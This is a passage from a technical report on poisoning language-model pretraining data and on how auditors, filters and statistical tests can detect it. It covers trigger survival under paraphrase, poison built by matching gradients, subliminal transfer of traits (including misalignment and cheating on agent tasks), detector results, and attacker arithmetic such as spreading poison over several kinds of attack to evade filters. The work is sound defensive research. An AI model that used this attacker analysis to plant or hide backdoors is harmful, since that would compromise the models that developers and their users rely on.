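Some cleaning methods remove the visible triggers and leave the others. Developers often have a language model paraphrase existing examples to make new training data, and Wu and colleagues tested which triggers survived this. Rare words never survived, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of examples. A trigger based on the topic of AI survived in at least 99.58% of examples, and one based on the format of the answer options survived in all of them. Models trained on the paraphrased data still had the backdoor, and both surviving triggers activated it more than 99% of the time.

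### Triggers that never appear in the corpus

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can search the corpus for it, but the trigger may not be there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response when neither appeared in the training data. They intended the method for a benign use, letting the owners of a body of text prove that someone had trained a model on it.

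The method relies on gradients, which determine how a model's weights change when it trains on a passage. The researchers took a model they had already trained and computed the gradient that the secret prompt and response would produce. They searched for other passages whose combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction. Training on those passages changes a new model's weights much as training on the secret prompt and response would, although the passages share no sequence of words with them.

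Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.003% of the tokens, or about 1 in 33,000. In the largest model, every token of a five-token secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, compared with 80% of tokens in the middle model and 20% in the smallest. By chance, about one token in 2,500 would rank that high. This measure is a good test of whether a model has seen the data, but it is a much looser standard than an attack success rate, because a token can be among the top 20 without the model ever producing it. They also noticed that the number of poisoned passages seemed to matter more than their share of the data, in line with the near-constant count.

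The poisoned passages themselves are easy to spot. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make them read naturally, and they report that a perplexity filter or a text-quality classifier can remove them. An inspector who reads documents one by one would therefore catch this poison more easily than Hu and colleagues' declarations, even though its trigger is harder to find. If someone found a way to write such passages in fluent prose, neither reading the documents nor searching for the trigger would reveal the attack. Bouaziz and colleagues leave fluent versions to future work.

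### Traits carried by unrelated data

In the most extreme case, a reader could examine every word of the training data and find nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. The same procedure passed on misaligned behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (the version later published in Nature) reports that traits passed to the student even after the researchers removed references to them.

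*Beyond Owls* (2026) later extended the finding to the transfer of a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, but notes that the effect is sensitive to the precise setup. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that a preference for certain animals passed to the student in all eight new kinds of fine-tuning task it tested. It also presents a method for identifying and blocking the transfer without harming the student's performance on the task.

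Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The original team saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains those results. Nature Asia reports that the team considers the mechanism unclear and the traits it tested simplistic.

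The trait also seems to transfer poorly between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked dogs. The student named dogs as its favourite 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training, and the results for cats and tigers were no better. The reason may be that numbers are a poor carrier. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary language can pass a trait between models of different design. In its own experiments, seven traits mostly faded or held steady as they were passed through successive generations of models.

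This route currently looks unpromising for an attacker with 250 web pages. The students in these experiments trained only on the teacher's output, whereas in the reference case only one document in 40 million is poisoned. A model in pretraining also starts from random weights, so it isn't derived from the same model as the attacker's teacher. The risk is greater in fine-tuning, where developers often train one model on large amounts of text written by another. An inspector will learn little from reading that text, and the developer would do better to find out which model wrote it.

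### What detectors have caught

Few studies have measured how well an inspector recognises poison in language data, and nearly all of them concern fine-tuning, where datasets have thousands of examples rather than billions.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested four filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples. Their attack makes a model more likely to reveal the questions that other people contributed to its training data. It has no secret trigger, and the poisoned examples look like ordinary requests for a maths question on a given topic. Three of the filters were anomaly detectors, which learn what typical text looks like and flag whatever differs. The researchers ran each detector on the questions, the answers and both together. The fourth filter was a language model that judged the quality and safety of each example.

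An anomaly detector called CVDD did best. When applied to the answers, it caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but it caught none when applied to the questions. Five of the ten combinations the researchers tried caught nothing. Another detector, DATE, caught 40% of the poisoned examples, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. About 2% of the data was poisoned, so flagging examples at random would have done equally well. The language model caught 4.1% and also did no better than chance. It might have done better if the researchers had described the attack to it, but an auditor often could not do that either.

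Wu and colleagues tested two filters on their own poison. The first flags text with high perplexity, which should work against gibberish. When they set it to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poison in a set of multiple-choice questions and none in the two sets where the trigger was a subject. Flagging examples at random would have caught 5%. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. In the tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones.

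The second filter ranks examples by loss, a measure of how badly a partly trained model predicts the answer, on the assumption that poisoned answers are hard to predict. But the model had learned the poisoned answers especially well, and in two of the three datasets every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. Selecting for low loss would have separated the two perfectly in those datasets, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the direction may help. However, an auditor would have to know which direction to use, and the test required training a model on the poisoned data first.

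*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more successful method. It computes the gradient of each training example at the model's last layer, where the model chooses its output. Zhao and colleagues found that a clean example mostly pushes the weights in a few main directions. A poisoned example's push is spread over more directions because it also trains the model to link the trigger to the response. GradSentry scores this spread from 0 to 1 and flags examples with high scores.

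In tests on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, GradSentry caught every poisoned example. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words scattered over several parts of the input, and a biblical writing style, and poison rates ranged from 1% to 90%. GradSentry also caught every poisoned example from an attacker who had full knowledge of the method and added harmless sentences to the input and part of the correct answer to the output. On unpoisoned data, it wrongly flagged 2.8% of examples on average, ranging from 0.06% on two datasets to 10.6% on the hardest.

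These are good results, but all the attacks made the model add the same invitation to click on a malicious link. A declaration in a web page has neither a question nor a wrong answer, and Zhao and colleagues say that the method's use in pretraining needs further study. GradSentry also sets its threshold by plotting the scores of the whole dataset and looking for the dip between a hump of clean documents and a hump of poisoned ones. In the reference case, 250 documents among 10 billion would not form a visible hump. The method would then fall back on a fixed threshold of 0.7, although the best threshold in the tests ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8, depending on the model.

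The table compares the poison rates in these tests with the reference case. The shares of clean examples flagged by CVDD and the language model are calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Poisoned share in the test | Times the reference rate | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, on answers | 1 in 51 | 780,000 | 38.8% | about 1.3% |
| Language model as judge | 1 in 51 | 780,000 | 4.1% | about 5% |
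| High-perplexity filter | 1 in 2 | 20 million | 2.8%, 0% and 0% | up to 5% |
| GradSentry | 1 in 100 to 9 in 10 | 400,000 to 36 million | 100% | 0.06% to 10.6% (no poison present) |

The perplexity filter's test had equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, although the poison rates in the training data ranged from 2% to 10%.

A detector that scores each document separately against a fixed threshold should catch the same share of poison however rare the poison is. Most detectors in the table do not work that way. Furukawa and Oprea, for example, set their anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data because they knew that about 2% was poisoned. Small tests also cannot measure very low false-positive rates precisely. If a detector flagged none of 5,040 clean examples, the rule of three would only put its false-positive rate below 0.06%, so it could still flag up to 6 million clean documents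 in the reference corpus.

### Misses that come together

If an inspector with 10% sensitivity misses poisoned documents independently, the sampling formula gives it a 95% chance of catching at least one of 250 in a sample of 11.9% of the corpus.

That is unlikely when all 250 come from one attacker who used one method. The perplexity filter in the BenchDoor study caught no poison in two of the three datasets, rather than a random few per cent of each kind, but it would presumably catch most of the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used.

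Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they tested ONION, an older defence which deletes words that make a text less predictable. On one dataset, it cut the success rates of three attacks that insert words or sentences from 50–91% to below 6%. But the attack that uses a biblical style still succeeded 93% of the time, because no single word was out of place. On the other three datasets, ONION also failed against most of the inserted triggers.

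A sensitivity of 10% may therefore mean that the inspector recognises one kind of attack in ten and misses the rest. In that case, a sample of 11.9% of the corpus will almost certainly contain poisoned documents, but the inspector will catch them only if the attack is of a kind they recognise. The chance of that is about 10%, and reading the whole corpus would not raise it.

To calculate this in general, suppose that the attack is of kind j with probability wⱼ, and that the inspector's sensitivity to that kind is sⱼ. The chance of catching at least one poisoned document is then

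P(catch) = Σ wⱼ [1 − (1 − sⱼf)^K]

where f is the sampling fraction and K the number of poisoned documents, as before. The expression in square brackets rises steeply at low sensitivities and then flattens out. The average over several kinds of attack is therefore always lower than the result for the average sensitivity, unless the inspector is equally good at all of them. Assuming independent misses gives the most optimistic answer possible for a given average.

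The table shows three inspectors that all have an average sensitivity of 10%, with 250 poisoned documents.

| What the inspector catches | 1.19% of corpus read | 11.9% read | All of it read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each poisoned document with a 10% chance, independently | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| Half the documents in one attack out of five, none in the others | 15.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Every document in one attack out of ten, none in the others | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |

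For the inspector in the last row, reading ten times as much raises the chance of catching the attack by half a percentage point. Adding a second inspector that works differently would be better. If it recognised a different tenth of all attacks, the two together would have a 19% chance of catching the attack with the smaller sample, for twice the work instead of ten times.

A clean result from such an inspector is very weak evidence against an attack. If a developer's initial estimate of the chance of an attack is 10%, and the inspector reads 11.9% of the corpus and finds nothing, the estimate should only fall to about 9.1%. If the inspector's misses were independent, the same result would lower it to about 0.6%.

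Correlation between detections does help with removal. An inspector that has an independent 10% chance of catching each poisoned document would find about 25 of the 250 in a complete reading and leave 225, which is probably enough for the simple backdoor. One that recognises every document in a tenth of all attacks would have a 10% chance of removing all 250 and preventing the backdoor.

Real inspectors fall between these extremes. CVDD caught 38.8% of one attacker's examples, so documents written by the same method differ in how visible they are. If misses within that attack were independent, the auditor could compensate by reading 3.1% of the corpus instead of 1.19%. But an auditor can't use CVDD's sensitivity to that attack to predict its sensitivity to the next one.

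### Must an effective poison leave a trace?

A backdoor exists because the model learned something from the poisoned data that it would not have learned from clean data. The poisoned data must therefore differ in some way that a statistical test could detect, even if each document looks natural. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea in a theorem stating that an effective attack is always detectable. It also gives a detection procedure, the Conformal Separability Test.

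The test first scores how badly an example fits a dataset, for instance by its distance from the average of all examples with the same label. It uses these scores to define the set of examples that count as normal at a chosen confidence level, say 95%. A new example from the same source then falls inside the set at least 95% of the time. If two datasets are independent, a new example from each will fall inside its own set in at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of such pairs. If the rate is lower, one of the assumptions has failed. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that a successful attack must cause such a failure.

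The theorem does not depend on how the attacker writes the poison or how much computing power he has, but it makes assumptions about the data, few of which a web corpus meets. The examples must carry labels from a finite list, as in photographs sorted into categories, whereas pretraining text has no labels. The source must have been clean at some point, but a developer has no version of the web known to be clean. The clean data must also be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the examples would not change their statistical behaviour. Web text changes from one crawl to the next as news and fashions change, so a test comparing an old crawl with a new one would find differences even without an attacker.

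The definition of an attack is also narrower than the reference case. Esfandiari and colleagues say that it covers attackers who alter existing examples but not those who add new ones. They remark that sudden growth in Wikipedia's dataset would raise suspicion, but 250 new pages in a web crawl would not. The theorem also guarantees only that the test will do better than guessing. In experiments, the error rates were close to those of the best existing methods, but the data consisted of small images and traffic signs.

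Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, base a practical filter on a more modest version of the argument. They reason that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples reinforce one another, which should leave recurring patterns in the data. Their filter checks captioned images for signs such as a phrase that recurs under very different pictures. Across 19 attack setups, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and 5.4% of the clean ones. After filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the setups.

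Li and colleagues call their claim that these patterns separate poison from clean data "an empirical prediction, not a guarantee". Some attackers who knew the method evaded it, and the method also removed clean data from collections that contained no poison. Five of its six measurements compare images with text, so only the sixth, which counts recurring phrases, could be used on a text-only corpus.

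Even if every effective attack leaves a trace, the trace may be visible only when documents are compared. The refusals in the BenchDoor study are suspicious as a group but unremarkable one at a time. Hu and colleagues' declarations likewise stand out when someone sees the same odd instruction in many unrelated notes and manuals. A model is trained on all of these documents and can learn what they have in common, while an inspector who judges each one separately never compares them.

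## Screening every document: cost, false alarms and the attacker's reply

Factories inspect samples because inspecting every item costs too much or because the test destroys the item. Inspecting a document doesn't destroy it, and a small classifier can process dozens of documents a second. Developers already run classifiers over whole corpora to sort and clean them. Screening every document can also find most of the poisoned ones, while a small sample finds only a few.

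### What a full pass costs

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-trillion-token web corpus and a classifier that scores each page for educational value. The classifier learned from about 410,000 pages scored by a much larger model. Running it over the corpus took 6,000 hours of H100 graphics processor (GPU) time. At that rate, the 10 trillion tokens of the reference case would take 4,000 GPU-hours, or about $8,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

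Essential AI used a more capable classifier to label the subject, page type and quality of each document in *Essential-Web v1.0*. The classifier, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, processed all 23.6 billion documents in about a week on 512 GPUs, or roughly 90,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 10 billion documents would take 38,000 GPU-hours and cost $76,000. The classifier was trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model and ran 50 times faster, mostly because it generated 51 tokens per document instead of 791.

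A third project comes closest to a search for unwanted documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on related biology from 550 billion tokens of training data to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which takes little computation on ordinary processors. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier read the rest. The filtering took 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model, and about 70% of that went into preparing the classifier rather than running it.

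A large language model needs no special training for the job, but it costs more to run. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed batch prices of $0.05 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 and $4 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table applies these prices to the reference case. It adds 200 tokens of instructions and a 10-token answer per document, which raise the bill by a quarter.

| Reader | Cost of reading 10 billion documents |
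|---|---|
| FineWeb's educational classifier | $8,000 |
| Essential AI's 0.5B classifier | $76,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $625,000 |
| 32B model with long answers | $4 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $12.5 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $50 million |

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD arithmetic operations, and screening the same tokens with a model of q parameters takes about 2qD. Screening therefore adds a fraction q/(3P) to the computation needed for training. A screening model one-thirtieth the size of the trained model adds about 1%, and one of equal size adds a third.

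A developer who can afford to train on 10 trillion tokens can afford to have a small model read all of them. But the low prices at the top of the table apply only if a small classifier can learn the task. Penedo's and O'Brien's teams could train on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples because educational pages and biology papers are plentiful. Examples of poison are scarce, so a classifier would mostly learn the kinds the developer had thought of.

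### What the flags are worth

Suppose that an inspector reads the whole reference corpus with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in a million. It flags 225 of the 250 poisoned documents. It also flags 10,000 clean ones, so only one flag in 45 is correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

sK / (sK + φ(N − K))

where s is the sensitivity and φ is the false-positive rate. The table varies φ and keeps the sensitivity at 90%. The last column is the time one person would need to check all the flags at a minute each, working 2,000 hours a year.

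| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Flags per poisoned document found | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 444,000 | 830 years |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 44,000 | 83 years |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 4,400 | 8 years |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 45 | 1 month |
| 1 in 44 million | 225 | 2 | 1 day |

At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, one person checking the flags could find 225 of the 250 poisoned documents in a month, even though almost all the flags would be wrong. The published detectors for poisoned text raise far more false alarms than that. Even GradSentry's lowest rate was about 600 times higher.

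Published precision figures are a poor guide here because precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the target is in the test data. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents with a precision of 44% on the harder of two test sets. More than a third of the documents in the researchers' test data were targets. The same list flagged 8% of documents in pretraining data. At that rate, if one document in 40 million were poisoned, the list would produce more than three million flags for every poisoned document.

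### Adding a second stage

Screening in two stages can bring the false-positive rate down to one in a million even if neither stage achieves that alone. A cheap classifier reads every document and passes the ones it flags to an expensive model, which then reads only a small part of the corpus. If the two make errors independently, their false-positive rates multiply, and so do their sensitivities. The table shows the reference case with two stages, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, followed by a final check by a person who is assumed to make no mistakes.

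| Stage | Documents read | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B classifier | 10 billion | 225 | 10 million | $76,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 million | about 202 | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| Person | about 10,200 | about 202 | 0 | 170 hours |

Running the large model costs a thousandth of what it would on the full corpus. The pipeline misses 48 poisoned documents, 25 at the first stage and 23 at the second. Later stages cannot recover a document that the first stage passed, so the first stage should err toward flagging too many documents, and the later stages should filter out the false alarms.

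The calculation's weakest assumption is that the large model would repeat only 0.1% of the classifier's false alarms. Both models may often flag the same clean pages, for instance because they contain broken code or a mixture of languages. If the large model repeated 10% of the false alarms, a million clean documents would reach the human reviewer, who would need eight years to read them.

Results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that this worry is realistic. In the strictest version of its second stage, the classifier confirmed 11% of the pretraining documents that the term list had flagged and cleared the rest. Some of the confirmed documents were about the biology that the researchers wanted to remove, so 11% overstates the rate of repeated false alarms, but it is far above 0.1%.

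### Deleting without checking

A developer who only wants to stop the backdoor from forming can delete every flagged document without checking it. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, this removes 10,000 clean documents out of 10 billion. Even at a rate of 1%, the developer loses only 1% of the corpus. Sufficient removal can therefore work with a false-positive rate 10,000 times higher than localisation can.

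Developers routinely delete much more than that. Penedo and colleagues kept 1.3 trillion of their 15 trillion tokens for an educational version of the corpus. A model trained on a sample of that version scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 33% for a model trained on the same amount of data from the full corpus. O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document their term list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining data and 9.36% of the data for a final training phase. Their model averaged 55.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% without filtering.

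Deletion does more harm when the false alarms share a subject. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered out knowledge of certain biology topics, and their model's accuracy on questions about those topics fell from 40% to 30%, with 25% expected from guessing. A poison filter could cause a similar loss by accident. The prose declarations of Hu and colleagues resemble installation guides and repair notes, so a filter broad enough to catch them might delete much of the text from which a coding agent learns to install software.

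The developer also has to decide how many poisoned documents can safely remain. The 2025 experiments suggest that 100 can, but that threshold does not hold everywhere. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), a paper about the costs of backdoor defences, tested different numbers of poisoned documents on a model with 410 million parameters. The attack's success rate was 100% with 250 documents and still between 60% and 79% with 50, the latter by the most lenient of three measures. The two-stage pipeline above leaves 48, which might be too many in that setting.

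Filtering has to happen before training. A developer who finds the poison later could restart from a copy of the model saved before the first poisoned document, but this can mean repeating almost all of the training. Xu and colleagues point out that when 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way in.

### What ordinary cleaning lets through

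Every web corpus already goes through filters that remove spam, foreign languages and badly written pages. Graf and colleagues measured how much poison gets past them, using a method they call HALFLIFE. It follows a planted comment through three steps and multiplies the probabilities:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first factor is the share of crawled pages that have comments. The second is the share of planted comments that remain after software extracts a page's plain text. To measure the second without posting anything on live websites, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words.

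The last factor is the share of extracted pages that pass the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

Ordinary cleaning filters remove 94.5% of poisoned pages (their sensitivity) but also 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments (their false-positive rate), and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The filters score the whole page, and a short comment hardly changes the result. Using them to detect poison is therefore almost the same as discarding pages at random.

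This also explains why attackers gain little by polishing their comments. The researchers had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds and told it which ones had passed the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often.

The 0.13% estimate applies to one set of filters and a page chosen at random. It could be too high, because in a larger count only 23% of the pages with comment systems accepted posts without an account, and some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show. It could also be too low, because most of the random pages have no comments and an attacker would skip those. About 4% of the comments that appear on a page reach the corpus (71.9% × 5.5%), so an attacker would need about 6,300 successful comments to place 250 poisoned documents.

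A developer can close this route by stripping comments from pages during text extraction, as Graf and colleagues suggest. This works without anyone having to recognise the poison. However, it also removes all the useful discussion in comments, and attackers can still publish on their own sites.

### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish meant to spoil a model's output survived in 1.2% of documents, and poison that teaches a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%.

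For poison that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. False claims that one company's products are better than another's need no trigger, and they survived in 65.3%.

In the reference case, rewriting would leave about three of 250 gibberish documents, far too few to create the backdoor in the 2025 experiments. An attacker would need to plant about 21,000 documents for 250 to survive. Rewriting all 10 trillion tokens with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $3 million at batch prices, most of it for output.

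Rewriting does little against a trigger that depends on meaning, as the BenchDoor study found with topics. A faithful paraphrase of Hu and colleagues' declarations would presumably still state the same rule.

### Why a filter may only raise the price

Xu and colleagues argue that filtering cannot stop a determined attacker. If a filter catches a share p of the poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker must submit 250/(1 − p) documents. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Xu and colleagues consider neither number a barrier at the scale of the web. They think papers on filters should report how many extra documents a filter forces an attacker to submit, and they found no defence paper that does.

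The arithmetic is right on average. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter has a 90% chance of catching each one, fewer than 250 will get through about half the time. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of getting 250 through needs about 2,760, or 10% more. The argument's weaknesses are its assumptions about the attacker and the filter.

One assumption is that extra documents cost almost nothing, which is true of writing them. At Anthropic's standard prices, 25,000 documents of 1,000 tokens would cost $12.50 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. Making the documents varied also costs little, as Hu and colleagues' machine-written declarations show.

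Getting the documents into the corpus is harder. At the rates that Graf and colleagues measured, another filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents raises the number of successful comments an attacker needs from 6,300 to about 630,000. Comment platforms and site owners have their own reasons to stop a campaign of that size. An attacker can avoid them by publishing 25,000 pages on his own website, but then a developer who finds one page can remove the entire site from the corpus.

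The attacker also has to know p. If he prepares for a 90% filter and the developer's filter catches 97%, only 75 of his 2,500 documents survive. He can test his text against published filters, but not against private ones. He can try the trigger on the released model, but that may be months later, and if it fails he will learn little about why. He can protect himself by submitting many more documents than he expects to need.

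The most doubtful assumption is that the filter misses documents at random. Xu and colleagues say their conclusion holds for an "approximately independent filter", but detectors tend to recognise one kind of poison and miss another entirely. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and a filter catches every document from nine of them and none from the tenth. An attacker who picks one kind at random has a 10% chance of getting through, whether he submits 250 documents or 25,000.

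The attacker would do better to submit ten different kinds, with 250 documents of each. If the filter catches or misses each kind independently, he has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The total is 2,500 documents, the same as for a filter that misses at random. But inventing ten kinds of poison that all teach the same backdoor is much harder than writing 2,500 variations on one. The filter would also almost certainly catch several of the ten, which gives the developer a chance to notice the attack.

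### How extra documents expose the attacker

An attacker who submits more poisoned documents to get past a filter is easier to detect by sampling the corpus before it is filtered. The auditor needs to read about 3/K of the corpus, where K is the number of poisoned documents in it. With 2,500 poisoned documents in the unfiltered corpus, the auditor needs to read 0.12% of it, compared with 1.19% for 250.

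The table shows this for filters of different strengths. Its figures apply when the unfiltered corpus has 10 billion documents, the filter removes few clean ones, and the inspector recognises every poisoned document in the sample.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Poisoned documents needed | Successful comments needed | Sample size before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 6,300 | 119 million |
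| 90% | 2,500 | 63,000 | 12 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 630,000 | 1.2 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 6.3 million | 120,000 |

The number of poisoned documents multiplied by the required sample size is always about 30 billion, or 3N. If the attacker plants ten times as many documents, the auditor therefore needs to read only a tenth as many. Reading 119 million documents with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $600,000, while reading 12 million would cost about $60,000.

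The auditor can save still more by sampling the documents the filter rejected. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents rejects 2,250 of them along with 10 million clean ones. About one in 4,400 rejects is poisoned, so a random sample of 13,300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned document. A person could read that many in under two months. The claim that filtering only makes an attack harder applies to developers who discard the rejects unread.

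Ordinary cleaning does not help the auditor in the same way, because it removes clean text almost as often as poison. HALFLIFE estimates that 250 poisoned documents in the finished corpus correspond to about 4,500 in the extracted text before filtering. But if 7.2% of clean pages pass the filter, the unfiltered text has 139 billion documents, and poison is only slightly more common there than in the finished corpus. An auditor sampling the unfiltered text would have to read about 92 million documents instead of 119 million. The sample shrinks by a factor of r/(1 − p), where r is the share of clean documents that pass the filter and p is the share of poisoned documents it removes. This factor is large only if clean documents pass much more often than poisoned ones.

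The inspector must also be able to recognise the poison. If the filter discards a page for bad grammar, nobody learns that the page was poisoned unless it is also checked for poison. If an attacker finds a form of poison that the filter never catches, he has no reason to submit more than 250 documents. The auditor must then again inspect a sample of 119 million, using an inspector that can detect poison that the filter misses.

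## How strong a signal must be when poisons are this rare

Many detectors give each document a score, such as its perplexity or the score GradSentry computes, instead of labeling it poisoned or clean. An auditor with scores for the whole corpus can look for an excess of high ones, even if no single document looks suspicious enough to flag. Statisticians have worked out how far a few unusual scores must stand out from many ordinary ones for this to succeed. They were studying other problems, such as finding a covert signal in a few of many radio frequencies, but the same mathematics applies to documents.

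In the standard model, the scores of clean documents follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of poisoned documents follow the same distribution, moved up by an amount μ, called the shift. A better detector produces a larger shift. For example, an inspector with a sensitivity of 90% has a shift of 3.6 if its false-positive rate is 1%, and 6.0 if that rate is one in a million.

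### The detection boundary

The theory describes rarity and strength with two numbers, β and r:

K = N^(1 − β), so β = 1 − ln K / ln N

μ = √(2r ln N)

A larger β means rarer poison, and in the reference case β is 0.76. The highest score among the 10 billion clean documents is, by chance, roughly √(2 ln N), or 6.79. If r is below 1, a typical poisoned document scores lower than that.

In the late 1990s, the statistician Yuri Ingster found the smallest r at which detection is possible. As Donoho and Jin (2004) state it in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, the boundary is:

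r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, an auditor can make both false alarms and misses as unlikely as desired if N is large enough. Below it, every test of the scores approaches the performance of a coin toss as N grows. In the reference case, the boundary is r = 0.26, or a shift of about 3.5.

When β is above 3/4, the formula for the shift simplifies to √(2 ln N) − √(2 ln K), which is 6.79 − 3.32 in the reference case. The first term is roughly the highest clean score, and the second is roughly how far the highest of K poisoned scores rises above their average. Presence detection therefore becomes possible when the highest poisoned score is about equal to the highest clean score.

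### What higher criticism computes

The best possible test requires the auditor to know K and μ in advance. Donoho and Jin proposed a test that needs neither value and has the same detection boundary. They called it higher criticism, a term from the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told a story about a psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce an average of 12.5.

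Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels of significance. The auditor first turns each score into a p-value, the probability that a clean document would score at least as high. The next step is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and calculate, for the i-th smallest, p₍ᵢ₎:

HCᵢ = √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

HCᵢ is the number of documents at or beyond that level, minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that number. The test statistic is the largest HCᵢ among the smaller half of the p-values. Taking the maximum means the auditor doesn't have to guess where the excess will be.

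The smallest p-values can produce a huge HCᵢ by chance, so Donoho and Jin recommend leaving out those below 1/N. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014), reports simulations in which the largest HCᵢ in a clean dataset of 125,000 scores exceeded 3.30 only 5% of the time. Their approximation gives a threshold of about 3.4 for 10 billion scores.

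Suppose the reference corpus contains 50,000 poisoned documents with a shift of 2.5. About 2,870 clean documents and 310 poisoned ones score above 5. The clean count has a standard deviation of 54, so the excess gives an HCᵢ of 5.8, well above the threshold. An auditor who looked only at the highest score would have about a one in three chance of detecting this attack.

With 250 poisoned documents, higher criticism loses this advantage. Donoho and Jin show that the highest score alone has the same detection boundary when β is at least 3/4, meaning that K is no more than the fourth root of N, which is 316 for 10 billion documents. The highest score also works well when some poisoned documents are much easier to spot than others. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, prove that it has the best possible boundary for any β above 1/2 if the distribution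 of signal strengths has a tail at least as heavy as a normal distribution's.

### From detecting an attack to finding the documents

Locating the poisoned documents requires a much larger shift than detecting that some are present. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives two further boundaries. Above r = β, an auditor can separate most poisoned documents from clean ones with relatively few errors. Exact recovery, which means flagging every poisoned document and no clean one, requires r to exceed (1 + √(1 − β))². *Phase Transitions in Genome-wide Association Studies and Categorical Variable Screenings* (2019) describes a boundary between these two, at r = 1, above which an auditor can find nearly all the poisoned documents with no false alarms.

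The table applies these boundaries to the reference case and shows how many of the 250 poisoned documents would score above each of two possible thresholds, 5.92 and 6.79. On average, 16 clean documents score above the first threshold and 0.06 score above the second.

| Boundary | Shift | Poisoned documents above 5.92 | Poisoned documents above 6.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence detection | 3.46 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
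| Separating most of the poison | 5.92 | 125 | 48 |
| Nearly all, no false alarms | 6.79 | 202 | 125 |
| Exact recovery | 10.11 | 250 | 249.9 |

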